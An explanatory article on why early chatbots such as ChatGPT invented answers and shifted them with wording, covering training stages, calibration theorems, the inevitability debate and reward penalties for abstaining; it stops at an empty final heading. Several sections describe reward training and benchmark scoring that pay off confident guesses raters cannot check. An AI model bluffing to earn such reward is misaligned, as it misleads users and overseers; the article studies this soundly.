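# Why early chatbots made things up and changed their answers with the wording: proposed causes and how they were tested

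## Two failures of the first chatbots and the explanations offered

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let the public chat with such a model. Earlier that year, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a model that carries out written instructions. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat followed in 2023. These models shared two faults. They invented answers, and they changed their answers when someone reworded the question.

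When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it listed five limitations, starting with these two failures. The model "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. First, during reinforcement learning "there's currently no source of truth". Second, training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions that it can answer correctly. Third, training on human-written examples misleads the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the example reflects what its human author knows. OpenAI also reported that slightly changing the input, or repeating the same prompt, could change the result. For example, the model might claim not to know the answer to a question but answer correctly after a slight rephrase. OpenAI offered no explanation for this.

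In that example, the model had stored the fact but answered that it did not know it. ChatGPT also made up answers when it lacked the facts, so a complete explanation has to cover both errors. Together, they suggest that whether ChatGPT answered "I don't know" depended only loosely on what the model had stored.

### How developers make a chat-tuned model

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes those methods in detail.

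In the first stage, pretraining, developers take a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model responds to a question by continuing the text as similar text usually continues, so it may produce an answer or more questions. Ouyang and colleagues called the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. ChatGPT started from a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series.

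In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. For ChatGPT, the trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data. SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, or training a model to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. OpenAI's remark about what the human knows follows an earlier argument in the forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*.

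Next, people compare answers instead of writing them. Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. They used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer with a single number. Training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two answers' scores, *d*, predicts how often raters prefer the higher-scoring one, through the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Raters should be evenly split when the scores are equal and should prefer an answer that scores 2 higher about 88% of the time. For ChatGPT, trainers ranked several alternative versions of randomly chosen messages from their own conversations with the chatbot.

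The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human-written answers. To stop the model from exploiting quirks in the reward model, they also subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the model's token probabilities diverge from those of the SFT model. As a side effect, the penalty discourages the model from losing habits it learned during SFT.

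OpenAI's phrase about a missing source of truth describes this last stage, in which nothing compares the answer with the facts. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and predicts how much raters would like the answer, so a false statement that raters would believe can score as high as a true one. The ratings were also noisy. The raters who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another in 72.6% of comparisons. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

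Even so, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, the model it was trained from. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, such as summarization, it added made-up material in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Neither test measures what a model does when a user asks for a fact it lacks, so RLHF could still cause fabrication in that situation. But the results are evidence against any claim that training on human preferences made every kind of falsehood more common.

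### Confabulation and the errors that resemble it

A confabulation is a fluent, specific and false answer that a model gives when it lacks the knowledge. Chatbots newer than ChatGPT still produce them. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Three other chatbots each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation.

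Most papers call this hallucination, but they also apply that word to other errors. A model that says people use only a tenth of their brains is repeating a common misconception that it learned because much of its training text states it. Sycophancy is a shift towards what the user seems to believe or want, as when a model solves a sum correctly for one user but agrees with another who states a wrong total first. In a reasoning slip, the model has all the information it needs but uses it incorrectly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt and the correct answer is 1.

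These distinctions matter for any experiment because the errors should respond differently to the same change. More frequent mention in the training text should make a model confabulate less about a true fact but repeat a misconception more.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as confabulation. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D) under identical instructions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define the term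 in almost the opposite way. They reserve it for confident errors that persist through every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. They call errors that some variation corrects "semantic illusions", which would include the incorrect sotorasib answer.

Kim and colleagues counted both kinds in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions. Some variation produced the right answer for 62% of the questions the models first got wrong. Another 36% stayed wrong throughout, with no sign of doubt. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", these confident errors fell to 4%, and nearly a third of the questions moved into a separate category for expressed uncertainty.

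The counting rules make both results look somewhat stronger than they are. An error counts as a semantic illusion if any attempt gives a correct answer, and the median question in that class was answered correctly under only 13% to 17% of 30 rewordings, so some of these successes may be lucky guesses. Similarly, if no attempt is correct, one expression of doubt in any attempt removes a question from the confabulation class. But 62% is still a large share, which links the two failures and makes an invented answer to one wording of a question weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

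Writers also disagree about what to call the made-up answers. *Confabulation* (2024) argues against "hallucination" because the term implies that a program has sensory experiences and is less considerate towards people with mental health disorders, and because "confabulation" better signals a lack of malicious intent. "Confabulation" also comes from psychiatry, where it means filling a gap in memory with a falsehood that one believes. Willison (2023), a software developer, objected in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, a post for general readers, that this term is also unnecessarily human, and preferred to warn the public as bluntly as possible.

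### Calibration, wording and chance

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers measure that confidence in two ways, which can give different results. Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer in its output distribution. Verbalized confidence is the confidence expressed in the model's reply, in words or numbers, when someone asks how sure it is.

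Good calibration does not prevent confabulation. A model that has no information about a person's birthday and assigns each of the 365 dates an equal probability is perfectly calibrated. If it then states one date as fact, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, and the reader will have no warning. To avoid this, the model must also abstain when its confidence is low, by declining to answer or writing "I don't know". Fine-tuning could damage the probabilities, or leave them intact but fail to connect them to what the model writes. To tell which has happened, an experiment has to measure calibration and abstention separately.

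Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer caused by a change of wording or format that keeps the meaning the same. OpenAI's announcement mentioned it in the same sentence as a separate effect, that of trying the same prompt several times. Chatbots usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so two runs of an identical prompt can differ at one token and then produce different answers. Rewording changes the probabilities themselves. A user who rephrases a question once and gets a better answer, as in OpenAI's example, cannot tell whether the new wording or chance caused the improvement.

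Experimenters can separate the effect of wording from the effect of random sampling in two ways. They can use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The same prompt should then produce the same answer, so any remaining difference comes from the wording. They can also compare how much answers vary across many wordings with how much they vary across many runs of one wording. Random sampling may affect correctness less than the variation in text suggests. When Kim and colleagues sampled from Llama at a fairly high randomness setting, the text of its responses matched exactly only 34% of the time, but the labels the researchers gave them agreed 85% of the time.

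### The causes proposed in December 2022

OpenAI had given its reasons in one bullet point. A fuller list appeared in December 2022 on an online forum, where one participant asked why such a prominent and embarrassing problem had lasted for years. A commenter replied by going through the training stages in turn and explaining why made-up answers are especially hard to stop without causing too many refusals.

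According to the commenter, the model inherits a strong tendency to make things up from the pretraining objective. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reinforces this tendency if the example answers contain information the model does not have. Developers can avoid this to some extent by choosing example answers based on what the model seems to know.

RLHF could in theory undo the damage. The commenter pointed to proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score when it reports its true confidence, and to a rough substitute that penalises false statements heavily and "I don't know" lightly. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3, guessing beats abstaining on average only when the model's chance of being right exceeds 75%. But the training signal is noisy because wild guesses are sometimes right, so the model needs a great many examples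 to learn that guessing is a bad policy. It needs far fewer to learn a simple rule of behaviour. Another participant added that ranking answers records which one a rater prefers but not by how much, whereas the model has to learn how much worse an error is than an admission of ignorance.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would make some errors. If it abstains whenever its confidence falls below 95%, up to 5% of its answers will still be wrong. Raising that threshold would make it refuse more questions that it would have answered correctly, which is essentially OpenAI's point about caution.

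The last proposed cause was mistakes by the raters, especially on complex topics. The commenter considered these the most pernicious cause because they directly reward deception and more of the same training does not remove them, but suspected that they accounted for only a minority of the made-up answers. In a follow-up, the commenter speculated "wildly" that about 100 times more human feedback, with careful attention to the rewards, would be enough for models to express calibrated uncertainty well. The commenter contrasted the roughly 20,000 comparisons used to train WebGPT, an OpenAI system that looked up its answers on the web, with the roughly 300 billion tokens used to pretrain GPT-3.

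The list matches OpenAI's on SFT and the downside of caution, but splits the lack of a source of truth into two causes, noisy rewards and mistaken raters. Its main addition is pretraining. The commenter presented the list as a personal understanding and gave no measurements, so it is best read as a set of hypotheses.

Kalai and colleagues later proposed a cause outside the training stages, which was how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Developers who optimize for benchmark scores therefore end up favouring models that guess. Kalai and colleagues repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026).

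Explanations of prompt sensitivity came mostly from other work. Kim and colleagues suggest that associations in the immediate wording can lead the model to an answer that fits the context, even when it can produce the correct fact under another phrasing. Another possible explanation follows from the arbitrariness that Farquhar and colleagues describe. If a model gives two candidate answers nearly equal probability, almost any change in the prompt could switch it from one to the other. Sensitivity to wording would then be more a symptom of weak knowledge than a separate cause of wrong answers. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

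| Proposed cause | Put forward by | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining objective favours a plausible continuation over an admission of ignorance | The December 2022 commenter; Kalai and colleagues | Base models confabulate before any fine-tuning, and do so most about facts that are rare in the training text |
| SFT on facts the model lacks teaches it to guess | OpenAI; the commenter | Of two copies of one model, the copy tuned on unfamiliar facts invents more, including on questions outside the tuning data; fitting the examples to the model's knowledge reduces the effect |
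| RLHF rewards expressed uncertainty too noisily or too little | The commenter | Reward models score confident errors as high as honest doubt, or higher; a clear penalty for errors increases abstention where the model lacks the answer |
| Raters mistake false answers for true ones | The commenter | Errors collect where raters have trouble checking; more feedback from the same raters does not remove them, and better checking does |
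| Fewer errors cost more refusals | OpenAI; the commenter | Training for caution lowers the number of wrong answers but also makes the model decline questions it can answer |
| Benchmarks reward guessing | Kalai and colleagues | Under accuracy-only scoring, models that guess rank above models that abstain; developers who select models on scores that penalize errors get more abstention |
| Wording triggers misleading associations | Kim and colleagues | Some rewordings recover the right answer under greedy decoding, without adding any information |
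| Weak knowledge leaves candidate answers nearly tied | An inference from the definition of Farquhar and colleagues | Wording matters most on questions where repeated runs of one prompt already disagree, and little where the model is confident |

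## Theory: why a model fitted to text will state falsehoods

The December 2022 commenter blamed the pretraining objective for models making things up, but gave no proof. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that predicts text well will state falsehoods at a certain minimum rate, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know".

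An example from the first paper shows the conflict between prediction and truth. It is a made-up sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard works as intended when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if the same program writes whole sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false. No rule determines who ate what and where, so a good predictor has to spread its probability over all the plausible statements about lunches, most of which are untrue.

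Kalai and Vempala analyzed a simple setting in which the model writes without a prompt, each document contains at most one fact, and all the training documents are true. False statements far outnumber true ones, and the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. Under these assumptions, the share of falsehoods in a calibrated model's output is at least close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If half of all posts about lunches report a lunch that appears nowhere else in the training text, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. The result does not cover facts that follow a rule, such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule.

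### From generating statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues reached their more general result by connecting text generation to classification, the task of sorting items into categories. Researchers have studied for decades why classifiers make mistakes. If every text generator can also be used as a classifier, the same causes should produce errors in generated text.

The argument starts with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones (V) and errors (E). |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each group. The training text contains only valid statements. The next step is a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text, and are therefore valid, while the other half are errors picked at random. The language model takes this test in a simple way. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, the statement counts as "valid", and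 otherwise as "error". The misclassification rate is the share of test items that this rule gets wrong. The theorem is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

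The factor of two comes from looking at the rule's two possible mistakes. If the rule accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, while the test contains it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|). The statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Now suppose the rule rejects valid statements because they lie below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, its output falls below the threshold as often as real text does. At most |V| valid statements lie below the threshold, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the output below the threshold must be false. The factor of two appears again because real text makes up only half of the test.

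The bound is very close to the actual error rate for the model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 possible birthdays. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date, at 1/365, falls just below it. The rule therefore labels every date an error, including the true one, and its misclassification rate is one half. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

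### Why pretraining pushes δ towards zero

The theorem requires much less than full calibration, because δ compares the model with real text at only one threshold. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero. An auditor could estimate δ by sampling training text and the model's output and comparing the fraction of each that lies above the threshold.

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) that the model assigns to real text. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 90% of a model's output but only 70% of real text, so that δ is 0.2. Multiply the model's probabilities for those statements by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes:

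−0.7 log *s* + log(0.9*s* + 0.1)

At *s* = 1, where nothing has changed, the slope of this expression is −0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2, so lowering *s* slightly would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of this slope always equals δ. If a model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, its δ must therefore be zero at a minimum of the loss.

The loss here is the average over all text from the source, including text the model has not seen. A model that only repeats its training documents makes no errors if those documents are all true, but it is useless as a predictor because it gives every new true sentence a probability of zero.

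### Facts that appear only once

The reduction does not determine the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues work it out for arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the answers to other questions. Each training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know", which always counts as valid.

If the training data never answer a question, the model's output cannot depend on the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues' proof therefore treats the answer as if it were picked after training ended. On average, the classifier is then wrong at least half the time on such a question. Its misclassification rate is therefore at least about half of the "missing mass", the probability that the next example answers a question that the training data never answered. The model's error rate is at least about twice the misclassification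 rate, so it is at least about as large as the missing mass.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates it as the share of examples in the sample that occur exactly once. If one example is removed at random, the rest of the sample will contain no copy of it only if it occurred once. The share of one-off examples therefore measures how often an example is new compared with all the others, and the next example should be new about as often.

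For questions and answers, the corresponding quantity is the singleton rate, the number of prompts answered exactly once divided by the number of training examples, *N*. The bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question (the correct answer and "I don't know"). The term with *N* allows for chance, because the singleton rate only estimates the missing mass and a model can guess correctly by luck.

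If the singleton rate is 0.20 and there are 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. With 100 million training examples, the third term, which allows for chance, is about 0.015, so the model's error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. With 1 million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound drops to about 0.08 − δ. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the bound is negative even for a perfectly calibrated model, and therefore useless.

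Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound cannot be much higher. They construct a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data. When the training data has no answer to a question, the model abstains as often as the source does on that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 0.20. In this example, the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can guarantee is therefore between 0.18 and 0.20.

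These figures are shares of answers rather than of people, because the bound weights each question by how often it comes up. A celebrity whose birthday appears a thousand times therefore counts for far more than someone with a single obituary. All of the constructed model's errors are about people who aren't in its data, and when it names a date for one of them, it is almost always wrong.

The construction also explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model abstains on a question as often as the writers did, and that depends on what the writers knew. OpenAI made a similar point about human-written examples in fine-tuning.

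The error rate is for a program that draws its answers in proportion to their probabilities, and picking them another way can change it. Suppose that 1% of the source's responses to a birthday question are "I don't know". For a person missing from the data, the constructed model gives that response a probability of 1% and each date about 0.27%. A program that always output the most probable complete answer would therefore say "I don't know". It would avoid the error without further training, but its output would no longer be calibrated.

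### Errors with other causes

Some errors arise because the model is too weak for the task. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. They cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the sentence began with "She" or "He", so they get at least half of such cases wrong. Kalai and colleagues similarly attribute the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK to the model receiving the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. Models can also repeat errors in their training data, though the theorem excludes this cause by assuming that the data are true. Unfamiliar prompts, such as a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, can also cause mistakes. Some problems, such as breaking a code, take more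 computation than any program can perform in a reasonable time.

Invented references are harder to explain. Authors publicize their work, so an article's title usually appears in many places, including CVs, university pages and other articles' reference lists. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. But invented references were among the most notorious errors of early chatbots, and the singleton bound doesn't explain them. Both papers suggest that networks invent references because they store titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but neither paper derives an error rate from it.

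### What the bound does not explain

The bound constrains only models with a small δ. Pretraining encourages calibration, but SFT and RLHF train a model for other goals. If they raise δ to 0.18, the lower limit in the birthday example disappears. Measurements on GPT-4 suggest that fine-tuning raises δ, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. The theorem therefore gives a reason why a chat-tuned model would initially tend to confabulate, but not why the tendency survives fine-tuning. To explain its survival, Kalai and colleagues rely on their separate argument about how benchmarks are graded.

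A model that always abstains never states a falsehood. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model can have a large δ. If the training data answer 90% of birthday questions, its δ is 0.9, which is large enough that the bound no longer implies any errors.

A poorly calibrated model can still state falsehoods, however. A model that gives one wrong date a probability of 100% is badly calibrated and always wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether an uncalibrated model could avoid falsehoods. They returned to the original setting without prompts and measured how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Any model that innovates will, with high probability, also produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not prevent this if the model still innovates.

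Kalai and Vempala's result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a new statement can only be a guess, and most guesses are wrong. But many real facts are partly predictable. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern, and Kalai and Vempala expect fewer errors about such people. The theory is therefore most convincing for details such as birthdays, and less so for the many questions where a model can infer part of the answer.

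It is also hard to check on a real chatbot. The same fact can be worded in many ways, so researchers would have to count facts rather than sentences, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their measure of calibration takes too much computation to use on many models. They suggest that testing would be easier with artificial data in which each fact has a standard wording. Miao and Kearns have since tested the relationship between singletons, calibration and errors.

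### Are false answers inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) defended that conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using a different kind of proof. They assume that every question has one correct output and count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalization, which Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

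The proof lists every state a model can reach in training, along with every possible question. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first state's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the second state's, and so on. Every state is therefore wrong about at least one question. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all states up to that point in the list, so every state is wrong about infinitely many questions.

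Xu and colleagues choose the facts in this proof to contradict the model. The proof therefore shows that every model gets some possible set of facts wrong, but not that any model is wrong about the facts of our world. To connect the theorem to practice, they list tasks that need more computation than current models perform, such as listing every string of a given length from a two-character alphabet. The number of strings doubles each time the length increases by one. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover errors on problems within a model's computational ability. Recalling a birthday is such a problem, so the theorem does not explain the typical confabulations of early chatbots.

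In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues replied that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions that these cover, such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. The *Nature* version leaves out this exchange.

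Both sides can be right because they are making different claims. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to models with outside sources of knowledge. Their claim is about a model that learns only from examples and must eventually answer a question it has not seen. Such a model will be wrong under some possible set of facts, but a calculator would be wrong only if arithmetic were different, so that 3 + 8 had another answer. The counterexample is more relevant to whether a chatbot can avoid false answers in the actual world.

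Still, the reply overstates its case in two ways. First, a model makes these errors because it is calibrated, not because it is a base model, and the preprint notes that a base model that always abstained would make none. Second, the database program shows only that a narrow system can avoid errors. A chatbot has to handle far more questions, and the preprint cites other theoretical work finding that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

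After that reply, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the diagonalization argument and added one from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a model were wrong about only a finite number of programs, a table of corrections could fix those answers, and the model and table together would be the algorithm that Turing ruled out. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. However, the proof assumes that the model always answers yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues regard a refusal as a sign that the model is incomplete, while Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer to a problem that is too hard.

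A model can give wrong answers to infinitely many possible questions and still be wrong on only a tiny share of the questions people ask. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable but deny that this explains the problems of language models in practice.

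## Theory: how fine-tuning could teach a model to guess

The singleton bound does not explain why chatbots kept inventing answers after fine-tuning. Researchers have looked for an explanation in the example answers and reward used in fine-tuning, and in the benchmarks developers use to compare models.

### Imitating someone who knows more

OpenAI supported its 2022 remark about human-written examples with a link to a 2021 forum post about behaviour cloning. Copying a demonstrator works well if the model has the same information as the demonstrator. But a contractor who writes an example answer may remember the fact or look it up, while the model receives only the question and the finished answer.

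Let *h* stand for the fact that the demonstrator knows and *x* for the answer. The probability of each answer is then:

P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*)

The sum runs over every possible value of *h*. P(*h*) is the probability the model gives to that value before it sees an answer, and P(*x* | *h*) is the probability that someone who knew *h* would write *x*. A perfect imitator draws its answers from P(*x*). A program would produce answers with exactly the same probabilities if it picked a value of *h* at random from P(*h*) and then wrote what someone who knew that value would write.

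Suppose a user asks where a little-known botanist grew up. The model gives Vienna a probability of 50%, Prague 30% and Budapest 20%, based on her name and field. The contractors always looked up such facts and wrote a plain sentence naming the city. They would name Vienna only if it were correct, so the sentence naming Vienna gets a probability of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.2, or 50%. The sentences naming Prague and Budapest get 30% and 20%. "I don't know" gets zero, because no contractor wrote it. If the model's probabilities are accurate, its answer will be right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time, but it will always name a city as plainly as a contractor who had looked it up.

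The post calls this miscalibration, although the token probabilities in the example are perfectly calibrated. The miscalibration is in the wording, which expresses the demonstrator's confidence instead of the model's.

A model can also know more than its demonstrator, in which case it will imitate the demonstrator's ignorance. The same model can be overconfident in one field and underconfident in another. The problem can arise even when the model and the demonstrator have the same information. Suppose a person who is good at mental arithmetic demonstrates a task in which using a calculator slightly reduces the reward. A model that is worse at arithmetic will copy the person's habits and use the calculator too rarely.

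In principle, developers could put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt. The post calls this impractical because so much of what people know is implicit, and because the model fills any gap with a guess, so its output doesn't reveal that something was left out.

This argument describes a perfect imitator, so we cannot use it to predict how much fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts would change a real model. It also applies to pretraining, since the post treats prompting GPT-3 as behaviour cloning on a larger scale. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why SFT might fail to remove confabulation than of why SFT would make it worse.

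### Learning the habit of answering

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the stronger claim in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that supervised learning is not enough to prevent hallucination. According to the news site The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model to a graph of stored facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that uses the graph to produce answers.

One of his examples was a training question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns no new fact, only to give correct answers. Another question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the answer, "Solo", is missing from the graph, the same kind of training teaches the model to make up answers when it doesn't know, even though the example is true. Wrong examples can also teach a model to withhold information.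 This would happen if a contractor who had never heard of *Star Wars* answered "I don't know".

Schulman expected the same problem in models like Alpaca, a small model that developers had trained on answers written by a larger OpenAI model. He predicted that such a model would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more often, because it copies answers that rest on facts it doesn't have.

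Unlike the 2021 post, his version predicts that fine-tuning a model on a few thousand unfamiliar facts about films could make it invent more answers about chemistry, because the model would learn a general habit of guessing.

Matching the examples to what the model has already learned could help, but the people who write the examples usually don't know what it has learned. Removing unfamiliar facts might not be enough either, because if the model can answer every remaining question, the examples fit "always answer" and "answer only when you know" equally well. To separate the two rules, the data must also include questions that the model can't answer, paired with responses such as "I don't know."

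Schulman recommended including examples that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error. SFT could teach these behaviours, but he thought the model needed reinforcement learning to learn when to use them. He was fairly hopeful about short questions, because models seemed able to estimate whether they knew the answer.

### How large the penalty for an error must be

For reinforcement learning to teach a model when to abstain, the reward has to make abstaining worthwhile at the right level of confidence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average by answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To place the threshold at a chosen confidence *t*, the penalty must therefore be:

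*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues mistakenly give the penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct figure of 3.

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering when 80% sure |
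|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% confident. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives the equivalent penalty scheme, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for an error.

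Both schemes reward only the decision to answer or abstain. A model should answer whether its confidence is 76% or 99%, and it gains nothing by reporting that confidence to the user. Rewarding accurate statements of confidence would require a proper scoring rule, as the December 2022 commenter suggested.

RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022 had no such penalty. It relied on rankings, which don't record how much better one answer is than another, as a participant in the December 2022 discussion objected. Suppose every rater puts a correct answer above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. That order is consistent with a penalty of 0.1, which makes guessing worthwhile above 9% confidence, but also with a penalty of 9, which makes it worthwhile only above 90%. OpenAI's published rules for its models had the same gap in December 2025. As Kalai and colleagues point out, these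 rules rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without giving any numbers.

The objection is slightly too strong, because a reward model does produce numerical scores, based on how often raters agree. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and 73% prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Under the formula that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a correct guess would then score about 3 points more than "I don't know", and a wrong guess about 1 point less. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the model is more than about 25% sure. But that threshold depends on how consistently raters preferred one answer to another, when it should depend on how much harm an error does. If raters agreed unanimously that a wrong date is slightly worse than no date, the gap in score would be large even though the harm was small.

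The calculation also assumes that raters recognize the wrong answer. If they can't, guessing will pay at almost any level of confidence.

Schulman made the same criticism of rankings in his 2023 talk. Earlier, on the podcast TalkRL, he had said that when OpenAI trained WebGPT, a rater might spend half an hour comparing two answers and provide only "one bit of information", which answer was better. The raters also scored answers for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, but using those scores hardly improved the model. He worried less about random noise than about consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, because a large noisy dataset can be as useful as a small clean one.

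Longer answers also make the penalty harder to apply, because a scheme with only three outcomes has no obvious score for a reply that mixes true and false statements. ChatGPT often gave such replies, and Schulman mentioned the extreme case of a single error in 100 lines of code.

### When a guess can never lose

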